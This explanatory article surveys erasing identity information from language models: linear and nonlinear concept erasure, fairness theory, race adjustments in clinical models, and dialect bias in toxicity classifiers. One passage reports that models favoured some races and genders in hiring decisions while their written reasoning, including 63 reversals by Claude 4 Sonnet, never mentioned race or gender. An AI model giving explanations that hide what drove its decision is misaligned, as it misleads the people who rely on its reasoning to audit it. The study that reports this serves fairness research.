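# When language systems need identity information to treat people correctly

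## What does it mean to remove identity information from a language model?

Language models, and classifiers built on them, can often infer a writer's gender, ethnicity or region from a few lines of text, as well as which social group the text is about. Identity information is anything in a text, a voice or a model's internal state that reveals these things. Developers often try to remove it to prevent discrimination. In many settings this works, but in others it makes the system worse for the people they meant to protect.

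"He be working late" is a sentence in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans and some other people speak. The uninflected "be" means that he usually works late. A system with no information about dialect has to treat the sentence as faulty standard English, and will probably interpret it as "he is working late", which is about tonight. Identity information also matters for detecting abuse. If the first word is removed from "Muslims are vermin, drive them out", the rest could be advice on pest control. The sentence is abusive because it applies "vermin" to a group of people, so a filter with no information about the group loses most of the evidence of abuse.

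Engineers use *erasure* to mean taking identity information out of a system's input, training data or internal workings so that it cannot affect the output. The same literature also uses the word for a harm. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines that harm as output that de-emphasizes a person, group, language variety or topic it ought to reflect, where the omission repeats an unjust social or historical pattern. The paper excludes technical work on deleting information from model weights, but the technical operation can still produce the harm. One of the paper's examples is the blocklist, a list of forbidden words that developers adopt to prevent harmful speech but that can also prevent speech about race.

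### Kinds of identity information

The simplest kind of identity information is what speakers state about themselves, such as "I'm a Muslim woman from Leeds." The system doesn't have to infer anything, and if it removes this information, it ignores something the user chose to tell it.

A text can also mention a group without revealing anything about its author. "Gay", "Muslim" and "Black" are identity terms, words that name a social group, and they appear in insults, news reports, prayers and dating profiles. Whether the speaker belongs to the group strongly affects how a reader takes the sentence, but the term alone doesn't show whether they do.

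Dialect works differently because it reveals information about speakers that they did not set out to give. AAE and Black identity overlap only partly, so a system that equates them will misclassify both Black people who don't speak AAE and AAE speakers who aren't Black. But dialect also carries meaning of its own, as the habitual "be" shows, and a system needs it to understand a sentence even when the writer's identity is irrelevant.

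Voice adds pitch, accent and rhythm, which a listener or model may use to guess the speaker's age, sex or region. A transcript removes most of this information if the software transcribed the accented speech accurately.

Grammatical gender also matters in translation. The English "I went" doesn't show the speaker's gender, but a French woman would write *je suis allée*, with a final *e* that marks hers. A program translating from English into French has to pick a form, so it can't leave gender out.

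### Ways of removing it

Masking is the crudest method. A developer replaces a list of identity terms with a neutral placeholder before the text reaches the model. This is easy to apply and check, but it leaves in other clues to identity, such as names, dialect and places of worship.

Swapping changes the training data. For every sentence such as "he is a surgeon", the developer adds "she is a surgeon", so that both versions appear equally often and the data no longer associate the job with men. The model can still represent gender. Swapping causes problems when a sentence's accuracy depends on the group term, because the same mechanical rule turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth".

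The remaining methods that change the system itself operate on representations, the lists of numbers a model uses internally to encode words and texts. In adversarial training, a developer trains a classifier to predict the group from the main model's representations, while training the main model to do its task well and make the classifier fail. Ideally, the resulting representations are useful for the task and contain no information about the group. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that the removal is often incomplete and the training is hard to get right.

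Linear projection changes a model's representations without changing its training. It treats each representation as a point in a high-dimensional space, finds the direction along which the groups differ, and removes the differences between points along that direction. Early versions, from 2016, did this once for word vectors. Later versions repeated the step, training a new classifier after each round to detect any remaining group information, until the classifier did no better than guessing.

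Finally, a developer can prompt the model to disregard race or gender. The information stays in the input and in the model's representations, so it can still affect the output if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

### Linear concept erasure, exactly

Linear projection has an optimal form, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived in *LEACE* (the name stands for "least-squares concept erasure"). Let $X$ be the representation of a randomly chosen text, and let $Z$ record its group, with a 1 in the slot for that group and 0 in the others. Shift both so that their averages are zero. The problem is then to choose the matrix $P$ that solves

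$$\min_P \; E\|PX - X\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX, Z) = 0.$$

The expression on the left is the average squared distance between a representation before and after the edit, so minimising it keeps the change small. The constraint on the right requires every number in the edited representation to be uncorrelated with group membership.

That constraint is equivalent to a very simple condition. For the $i$-th number in the representation and the $j$-th group,

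$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = \Pr(Z=j)\,\big(E[X_i \mid Z=j] - E[X_i]\big).$$

Every group has some members, so the probability of belonging to it is not zero. The covariance can therefore be zero only if the group's average representation equals the overall average. If that holds for every group, all the groups have the same average representation. A linear classifier adds up the numbers in a representation with fixed weights, so its average score for a group depends only on the group's average representation and is then the same for every group. Belrose and colleagues prove the stronger result that, under any convex measure of error, no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess. They call this property linear guardedness.

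The solution has a closed form, so nobody has to search for it by trial and error. For a representation $x$ that has not been shifted,

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} Q\, W\,(x - E[X]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, $Q$ projects onto the directions that covary with the group, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from $x$. For two groups, this removes only one dimension.

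The formula does not depend on why two groups differ. Suppose a developer erases gender from representations of texts, half of them about women and half about men. Suppose also that two of the numbers in each representation have plain meanings, although real representations are messier. The first measures how strongly the text suggests nursing, and it is higher for texts about women only because the model learned a stereotype. The second indicates whether the text contains words like "she" or "queen".

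| | Suggests nursing (stereotype) | Contains feminine words (fact) |
|---|---|---|
| Average, texts about women | 6 | 8 |
| Average, texts about men | 2 | 0 |
| Overall average | 4 | 4 |
| Covariance with "woman" | ½ × (6 − 4) = 1 | ½ × (8 − 4) = 2 |
| Average after erasure, either group | 4 | 4 |

A text about a woman that started at her group's average, (6, 8), moves to (4, 4), as does a text about a man that started at (2, 0). This removes both the stereotype and the record of whether the text said "she". Researchers distinguish factual gender, which the text states, from stereotypical gender, which a reader guesses from associations such as "nurse". The covariance constraint applies equally to both, so the method closed the factual gap as completely as the stereotypical one, even though the factual gap was wider in this example.

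Removing an attribute does little harm when it really is irrelevant. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to erase information about a document's language or source, so that a search would match texts by subject matter. In one multilingual test, the share of searches whose top result was the right document rose from 18% to 83%, and performance on unrelated benchmarks did not suffer. They warn, however, that the projection can also distort a document's content wherever that content is correlated with the erased attribute.

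An experiment on grammar shows the opposite extreme. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of several language models. In Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen dimensions left the error at 0.69, so the harm came from the specific dimensions they deleted.

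*LEACE* guarantees protection only against linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a more flexible classifier, such as a small neural network, may still recover the group. The developer also has to estimate the averages from a sample, so they are equal on that sample but not necessarily on new text.

### The case for removal

The moral argument for removing identity information is that an employer should treat two applicants alike if they are alike in everything that bears on the job, and that the surest way to stop a system from using race is to remove information about race. A ban on using a trait is also easier to state and audit than a rule that permits some uses and forbids others.

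The law is often another reason to remove identity information. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A company that lets a model read an applicant's race and then asks the public to trust that race made no difference is in an awkward position.

Developers also had a technical reason to do more than delete the identity label from the data, because proxies for it remain. A first name suggests gender, a college may suggest race, and a turn of phrase may suggest either. Anonymising a CV by hand means finding all of these, and an employer has good reason to read some of them, such as the college. Erasure inside the model is meant to neutralise the inference regardless of which clue it came from.

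*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gives the best evidence that the promise can hold. Karvonen and Marks made versions of 111 real CVs from information-technology workers, changing only the name and pronouns to signal a Black or White, male or female applicant. A model then decided whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fairness principles.

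In a simple set-up the instructions worked, and gaps between groups were close to zero. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added details that a real employer would supply, such as a company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These gaps consistently favoured Black over White applicants and female over male applicants. The models' written reasoning did not reveal these preferences. In 63 cases where the reasoning model Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on an otherwise identical CV, its explanation never mentioned race or gender.

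Karvonen and Marks edited the internal states of four open models. At each layer, they computed the average internal state for each group, using a separate set of invented scenarios, and took the difference between the averages as the direction for race or gender. While the model read a CV, they shifted its internal state along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups, at every word and every layer. This edit is closely related to the projection described above. The gaps typically fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race in a CV was membership of an alumni network, either at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. Because the race direction was derived from other material, the edit seems to have affected the model's inference about race and not merely its reaction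 to certain names.

The edit mostly did little harm to general performance. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. But the edit also appears to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general. In the realistic setting, the model accepted 53.5% of applicants before the edit and 67.0% after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but the gaps between groups were at most 12 points, so raising the disadvantaged groups to the level of the favoured ones would not lift the overall rate by 13.5 points. The study covers only two races and two genders, and most of its scenarios lacked a detailed job description.

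Even so, it is a success, partly because of its design. The paired CVs were identical in everything relevant to the job, so the correct decision could not depend on the group. The researchers also wanted only to stop race and gender from influencing a decision, not to remove every demographic concept from the models.

### Measuring the price

Most research on erasure uses two collections of text. Bias in Bios, from 2019, consists of short biographies from the web, each with a binary gender label and one of 28 occupations. The version now in circulation has 399,423 biographies. Researchers erase gender and then check how well a classifier can still predict occupation. DIAL consists of about 176,000 tweets, each labeled for mood (happy or sad) and for dialect (African American English or standard American English). Papers often call the dialect label "race", but it is a guess based on language,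 not something the writers reported about themselves.

To test the erasure, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the erased attribute from the model's representations. The probe's accuracy should be no better than guessing, while the model's accuracy on its main task should stay high.

Early results suggested that erasing identity information reduced accuracy only slightly. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the biographies' representations in BERT, a language model from 2018, accuracy on occupations fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also measured how much more often the classifier correctly recognised, say, female nurses than male ones. Combined over all occupations, that gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased representations. Erasure makes the average representations of men and women equal across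 all biographies, but not necessarily among nurses or surgeons, and a refitted classifier can exploit the remaining differences.

Methods that also guard against nonlinear probes have caused larger drops in task accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the whole distribution of representations the same for each group, not just the average. On Bias in Bios, their method lowered a gender probe's accuracy from 99.4% to 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for guessing, and accuracy on occupations fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. On DIAL, the dialect probe's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, and accuracy on mood fell from 75.8% to 70.2%.

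Much of that lost accuracy came from removing other useful information along with identity. The DIAL tweets are balanced so that dialect alone does not predict mood, and a rival method in the same comparison erased dialect more thoroughly while keeping mood accuracy at 73.9%. The newest result on the biographies suggests the same. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train a network to compress each representation into a form that is independent of gender but can be combined with gender to rebuild the original. With the gender probe at about 56%, their method kept roughly 74% accuracy on occupations, compared with 56% to 61% for the previous strongest method, by Akbari and colleagues.

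Better engineering has therefore considerably reduced the amount of useful information lost in erasure, and may reduce it further, but it cannot always eliminate the loss. Simai and colleagues base their theoretical guarantee on the assumption that everything worth keeping in a text is statistically independent of the attribute to be erased. They acknowledge that when the two are related, no method can perfectly erase one and perfectly preserve the other. Occupation and gender are related in Bias in Bios, for example, since women make up very different shares of its nurses and its surgeons.

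## When is a link between identity and the right answer spurious?

A system could use the link between gender and occupation in Bias in Bios to guess people's jobs, but whether it should depends on where the link comes from. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link in the training data that a system should not rely on for the task at hand. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that researchers often use the term without formally defining it and disagree about what it covers. Some count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, because they think no word should reveal the answer by itself. Others follow an older usage from the study of causation and apply the term only to correlations with no direct causal explanation.

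### Three sources of a correlation

A group may correlate with a label because the labels are biased. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes an algorithm for finding patients who needed extra care. The algorithm measured how ill people were by their past use of health care. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, and some of them appeared ineligible for services despite being in worse health. Giving such an algorithm each patient's race would only help it reproduce the error more exactly.

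Groups may also really differ on average. Suppose that posts from one town are abusive more often than posts from another. A filter that treated every borderline post from the first town as more suspect might make fewer mistakes overall, but it would penalize each resident for other people's posts. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* reports that critics in medicine raise the same objection to judging a patient's risk by the average for the patient's race. The supposed average may even be wrong. A standard formula for kidney function raised the result for every Black patient by about 16%, based on the conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, this made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnoses and access to transplants.

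Finally, the same evidence can mean different things in different groups, as with the "be" in "he be working late". Here, knowing the writer's group helps a reader work out what the writer meant, but not whether the writer is a good or bad person. A system interpreting a text has good reason to use the writer's group only when the text's meaning differs between groups.

### A worked example

Suppose a word is usually a friendly greeting in dialect A and an insult in dialect B. A moderator collects 150 posts containing the word and knows the right answer for each.

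| | Offensive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect A | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Dialect B | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Both | 78 | 72 | 150 |

A group-blind filter that looks only at this word has to treat all 150 posts alike. Since 52% of them are offensive, it makes the fewest errors by flagging everything. Its 72 errors are then all false positives, and 54 of them fall on the 60 posts in dialect A.

A group-aware filter flags the word only in dialect B. It makes 24 errors, wrongly flagging 18 harmless posts in dialect B and missing 6 offensive posts in dialect A. This is an improvement over the group-blind filter, but that filter caught the six offensive posts. If those posts attack other speakers of dialect A, the people who gain most from the new filter also lose some protection.

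The table alone does not prove that the word has two meanings, because the counts could look the same if writers in dialect B were more abusive whatever words they used. The moderator can check by comparing posts that don't contain the word. If those posts are offensive equally often in both dialects, the gap is specific to the word. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the word's effect depends on the dialect. A gap of the same size in posts with and without the word would be a main effect of dialect, which is a difference in group averages.

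Suppose that the annotators don't know dialect A and mistake 36 of its 54 harmless posts for insults, as annotators have done with tweets in AAE. The labels then mark 42 of the 60 dialect-A posts (70%) as offensive. A group-aware filter trained on these labels flags the word in dialect A as well, so it makes the same 72 errors as the group-blind filter. A developer who tested the filter on the same labels would not notice, because they would count only 36 errors and report 76% accuracy when the true accuracy was 52%.

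Comparing posts with and without the word would not help much either, since the wrong labels shrink the gap between the dialects from 70 percentage points to 10. Just 25 wrong labels would have been enough to tip the majority in dialect A. Someone who understands dialect A has to relabel the posts, because giving the filter access to dialect cannot correct the labels.

### Why more information should not hurt, and when it does

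With correct labels, the group-aware filter did better because a rule with access to the group can use it when it helps and ignore it otherwise. The best rule with that access therefore cannot make more errors on average than the best rule without it.

To put this formally, let $p(x,z)$ be the probability that a post with text $x$ from group $z$ is offensive. As Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, set out, the most accurate rule flags the post when this probability is at least one half. Its chance of error on such posts is therefore the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. If $p(x)$ is the corresponding probability when the group is unknown, then

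$$E\big[\min(p(X,Z),\,1-p(X,Z))\big] \;\le\; E\big[\min(p(X),\,1-p(X))\big].$$

In the worked example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.16, or 24 errors in 150. The right side is 0.48, or 72 errors. The two sides are equal if every group's rate is on the same side of one half. If 60% of the dialect-A posts had been truly offensive, both filters would have flagged every post, and knowing the dialect would not have helped. For a yes-or-no decision, then, knowing the group is useful only if it changes the best answer for someone.

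This result describes the best possible rule, but a developer has to learn a rule from a sample. Lipton and colleagues warn that their optimality results assume complete knowledge of how the data arise, and that unbalanced or unrepresentative data can be a serious obstacle. If a word is harmless 90% of the time in both dialects, but the training data contain only three dialect-A posts with that word, there is a 2.8% chance that at least two of the three are offensive. A filter that learns each dialect separately would then flag the word for every speaker of dialect A. A group-blind filter that pooled the three posts with a large number from dialect B would almost never make this mistake.

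An improvement in the average can also hide a loss for one group. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) constructs a case with 101 people in which the right answer depends only on sex and age.

| | Right answer | Errors without sex and age | Errors with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 young women | No | 0 | 24 |
| 25 young men | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| 25 older women | Yes | 25 | 0 |
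| 27 older men | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 50 | 24 |

The model adds one amount to a person's score for being young and another for being female, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. To be right about older men, it has to start from a negative score. To be right about young men and older women, each amount must be large enough to make the score positive by itself. A young woman's score includes both amounts, so the model wrongly answers "yes" for all 24 young women. A model with a separate term for young women would get everyone right. The errors occur because the model is too simple to use the group information properly, but such simple models are common in medicine.

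Suriyakumar and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on sleep apnea. Adding sex and age to a model trained on 1,152 patients lowered its training error from 20.4% to 19.4% overall and from 38.1% to 26.8% for women under 30. But the error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Those increases amount to only a few patients, although the researchers report that they also saw the effects in test data.

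One proposal sets two conditions for using group information. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as those of a model without the information, and no group should be able to get better predictions by claiming to be another group. A developer can check both by training one extra model that ignores group identity and comparing errors group by group. If a group gets less accurate predictions when the information is used, the developer can give that group the extra model's predictions instead.

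### What should a system ignore?

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, argue that a system should treat people alike if they are alike for the task at hand. Let $M(x)$ be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person $x$. Their condition is

$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x,y),$$

where $d$ measures how different two people are for the task, and $D$ measures how different their chances are. A small difference between two people can therefore justify only a small difference in treatment.

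Measuring $d$ correctly may require knowing people's groups. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose culture steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer that wants talent but knows only the majority's customs will recruit from finance. Because it ignores group membership, it may pick the wrong members of the minority even if it hires the same share of each group. A choice of degree indicates different things about talent in the two cultures, just as the word means different things in the two dialects.

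Somebody has to supply $d$, which Dwork and colleagues call one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. For the posts, the measure would have to place a greeting in dialect A close to a different greeting in dialect B and far from the same word used as an insult, which requires the knowledge that the group-blind filter lacked.

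Lipton and colleagues examine a popular compromise in which developers use people's group membership to equalise outcomes while training a system, but do not give it to the finished system. They simulated past hiring decisions based only on work experience. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and women tended to have longer hair. When they applied one such method to equalise hiring rates, the system began to favour long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

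Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, after changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections to simulate past discrimination. The method turned 43 predicted admissions into rejections. Five of those applicants were women whose other characteristics resembled those of the men. Lipton and colleagues prove that setting a separate threshold for each group achieves equal rates with the least loss of accuracy. It also preserves the ranking within each group.

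Their argument is about distributing jobs and places, where the law may forbid separate thresholds, though they acknowledge that the legal status of such treatment is disputed. It doesn't settle whether equal rates are the right goal. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that these methods ignore why the groups differed. But the same danger exists in language. A toxicity classifier that had to flag both dialects equally often, without access to dialect, could learn not to flag posts with certain spellings, even harmful ones.

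Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a common test, in which a developer changes something irrelevant in a text and checks that the output stays the same. Let $Z$ be the attribute that should not matter, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had the value $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

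One experiment gives a good reason to want invariance. Researchers trained classifiers to predict whether readers would find an Amazon review helpful, using data in which they had arranged for negative reviews to count as helpful more often. Ordinary classifiers relied on that link, and their accuracy fell below chance when the test data strongly reversed it. Classifiers trained with a penalty that encouraged invariance lost some accuracy on data like the training set but did better on data unlike it. A difference in group averages can shift from one setting to another in the same way.

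Invariance can also discard useful evidence. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful as a result. The reviewer's mood then changes the text in a way that also changes the right answer. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor excludes this part of the text even when it would be useful in every setting. They write that analysts must judge for each problem whether a given dependence is spurious. Such judgements can involve values as well as facts.

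Whether changing a text's dialect changes the right answer depends on what else stays fixed. If a developer keeps a word and changes the dialect around it, the right answer usually changes too, and a filter that gives the same answer will be wrong about one version. If the developer keeps the meaning, so that "he be working late" becomes "he usually works late", the right answer stays the same. A system can reliably treat those two sentences alike only if it can read both dialects, which requires information about dialect.

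Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that are irrelevant from features that are necessary but not sufficient. Changing the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" does not change the review's verdict. But whether "the differential will not grow" contradicts an earlier sentence depends on the word "not", even though plenty of sentences with "not" contradict nothing. They define two probabilities for a feature value $x_i$ and a label $y$:

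$$\mathrm{PN} = \Pr\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\, Y = y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = \Pr\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\, Y \neq y\big)$$

Here $Y(\cdot)$ is the label the text would have had after the change, with the rest of the text held fixed. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it would produce the label. A director's name has a low PN and a low PS. "Not" has a high PN and a low PS. The same is true of dialect in the worked example, if one looks beyond the single word, because the word's meaning depends on dialect but writing in dialect B does not make a post offensive.

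Joshi and colleagues then used repeated linear projection to erase one feature of each kind from RoBERTa-large, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks they had planted in the data, and erasing it had no significant effect on accuracy. The necessary feature was the word overlap between the two sentences. Once about 300 rounds of projection had largely removed it, accuracy fell sharply on sentence pairs that share many words but do not follow from one another.

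Neither feature concerns identity, so the experiment supports the case about dialect only by analogy. Later theory suggests that a gentler projection would not have avoided the loss. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that any two projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions if a developer then retrains an ordinary linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

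Joshi and colleagues also tried balancing the training data so that word overlap no longer predicted the label. This generally helped the model, but a probe still detected the overlap with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% before. If a feature is necessary for predicting the label, the model has to combine it with other features, so it keeps the feature even after the misleading correlation is gone. By the same reasoning, finding dialect in a toxicity classifier with a probe does not show that the classifier is biased.

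### A real case: family history and cancer

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, test in medicine whether the same evidence can mean different things for different patients. A family history of colorectal cancer raises a person's risk, but earlier studies had found that White patients know their family history better and that their doctors document it better. "No family history" in a Black patient's record may only mean that nobody asked or that the patient didn't know.

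Zink and colleagues followed 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69.1% of them Black and the rest White. Black participants reported a family history less often (5.9% against 8.4%), although slightly more of them developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). They then built two models of ten-year risk. The group-blind model used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The other model added race, both as a main effect and as an interaction with family history.

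In the group-blind model, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 for everyone. In the group-aware model, it multiplied the odds by 1.80 for White participants and by 1.02, almost no effect, for Black participants. The group-blind figure fell between the two and fitted neither group. The interaction between race and family history remained when the researchers adjusted for education, income and insurance, and when they treated "don't know" answers differently.

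Prediction improved only slightly. The researchers measured how often each model ranked a person who later developed cancer above one who did not, where guessing gives 0.5. This figure rose from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and stayed about the same among White participants. A main effect adds the same amount to every Black participant's score, so it cannot directly change their order. The improvement within that group must therefore come mostly from the change in how the model uses family history.

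The change in who counted as high-risk was larger. Black participants made up 66.1% of the riskier half under the group-blind model and 74.4% under the group-aware one. Most of that shift probably comes from the main effect, because so few Black participants reported a family history. Among people who reported none, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants. Zink and colleagues attribute this to factors including screening, access to care and environment. The study confirms that a record can mean different things in different groups, but much of the practical benefit seems to come from a group average. Using an average is easier to defend here than in moderation, because the task is to estimate risk and a high score leads to an offer of screening.

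Zink and colleagues caution that adding race can fail in other settings if a model overfits or learns from biased labels. They also see the adjustment as a way to cope with poor data. If doctors recorded family history equally well for everyone, there would be much less reason to include an interaction between race and family history. Better records would not reduce the need for dialect information in the same way, because a word can mean different things to different speakers even when the data are accurate.

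## Does hiding dialect stop toxicity classifiers from flagging African American English?

Researchers in toxicity detection have tried both hiding dialect from classifiers and helping classifiers use it. A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how rude, offensive or abusive a text is. One of the best known is Perspective API, from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that in December 2018 it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. "His ass" is an ordinary way of saying "him" in African American English, and speakers of the dialect don't find it toxic.

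### How annotators' mistakes reach the classifier

Abuse is rare in a random sample of tweets, so researchers who want examples of it usually search for slurs and swear words. Some of those words are common in everyday AAE, so the search also returns many harmless AAE tweets. Paid annotators then label each tweet, often seeing only its text and not who wrote it or to whom. An annotator who doesn't know AAE may take "his ass" as an insult. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the words, spellings and grammar of AAE as signs of toxicity. It then flags other AAE tweets, including some that the annotators would not have labeled toxic.

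Sap and colleagues traced this process in two collections of tweets that many researchers use to train classifiers. The 2017 dataset has 24,783 tweets, which its creators collected by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech. Annotators labelled 83% of them offensive or hateful. The 2018 dataset has 99,996 tweets and combines a random sample with tweets likely to be abusive. Annotators labelled 32% of them abusive or hateful.

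In the 2017 dataset, the label "offensive" had a correlation of 0.42 with a tweet's estimated probability of being AAE. In the 2018 dataset, the label "abusive" had a correlation of 0.35. Sap and colleagues recalculated the correlations many times, leaving out all tweets with a different word each time, and almost all the correlations persisted. The exception was the label "hateful" in the 2018 dataset, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.141 to 0.047 when they left out tweets containing the n-word in its "-a" spelling, which many Black Americans use among themselves without hostility.

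These correlations don't prove that the labels are wrong, because the search terms may have picked out AAE tweets that really were more offensive than average. The correlations also depend on a program's estimate of which tweets are in AAE.

### How to guess dialect from a tweet

Almost all of this research relies on a dialect estimator that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) describe in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They used 59.2 million tweets from 2013 that were tagged with a location in the United States. They matched each tweet to its census area, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and recorded the shares of residents who were Black, white, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these shares across each user's tweets.

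A user's neighbourhood says little about any particular tweet, so the estimator also learns which words go with which neighbourhoods. It treats each message as a mixture of four kinds of language, one for each demographic group:

$$\theta_m \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha\,\pi_u), \qquad z_t \sim \theta_m, \qquad w_t \sim \phi_{z_t}.$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of four average shares for user $u$, and $\theta_m$ is the mixture for message $m$. For each position $t$, the model draws a kind of language $z_t$ from the mixture and then draws a word $w_t$ from that kind's vocabulary, $\phi$. Blodgett and colleagues set $\alpha$, which controls how closely $\theta_m$ follows $\pi_u$, to 10. Fitting the model finds the vocabularies and mixtures that best explain the tweets. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood may therefore get a low AAE score if its words are typical of other places.

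Blodgett and colleagues checked the result against what linguists already knew about AAE. They took 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", and found that 30 were at least as likely in the vocabulary for Black neighbourhoods as in the others. The habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent in tweets by users with high AAE scores as in tweets by users whose language matched white neighbourhoods. (Researchers call the latter "white-aligned" English.)

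The estimator detects AAE but makes many mistakes. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth, 2024) tested it on the 2013 tweets. The estimator found 64% of the AAE tweets, and 73% of the tweets it marked as AAE carried that label. The labels were themselves guesses, based partly on users' locations. The figures imply that the test had about equal numbers of AAE and other tweets. In the full collection, only about one tweet in 59 has the AAE label, so the same error rates would produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

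The estimator is even worse at predicting race, because AAE and Black identity overlap only partly. Sap and colleagues compared its scores with the race Twitter users reported in a survey and found a correlation of 0.21. Researchers can use it to compare large groups of tweets, but a platform that used it to identify Black users would often be wrong.

Random errors in the estimator would mix AAE and other tweets, which would make any difference between them look smaller than it is. But its errors may not be random. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, warn that the words a classifier treats as abusive may also be the words the estimator uses to recognise AAE. If so, the estimator would tend to pick out offensive tweets, and the measured bias would be too large. Researchers can test for this by comparing tweets by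 authors who state their own race.

### How much more often classifiers flag AAE

Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on each dataset and measured its false positives. Among tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset marked 46.3% of AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labeled abusive, the classifier trained on the 2018 dataset marked 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

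A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of AAE tweets but only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. The annotators had labeled nearly all of the AAE tweets toxic, so a classifier could match them by flagging nearly everything in AAE.

The researchers then ran the classifiers on tweets without toxicity labels. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the classifier from the 2017 dataset gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The other classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 24.6% of being "abusive", compared with 11.4% for white-aligned tweets. The paper's widely repeated finding that AAE tweets are up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive is based on these results.

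They also used 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for tweets by Black authors and 13.5% for tweets by white authors. This comparison doesn't use the dialect estimator, so the estimator's errors can't explain the gap. The gap is smaller than the one between dialects, as one would expect if many of the Black authors wrote little AAE. For both comparisons, Sap and colleagues assume without testing that the groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

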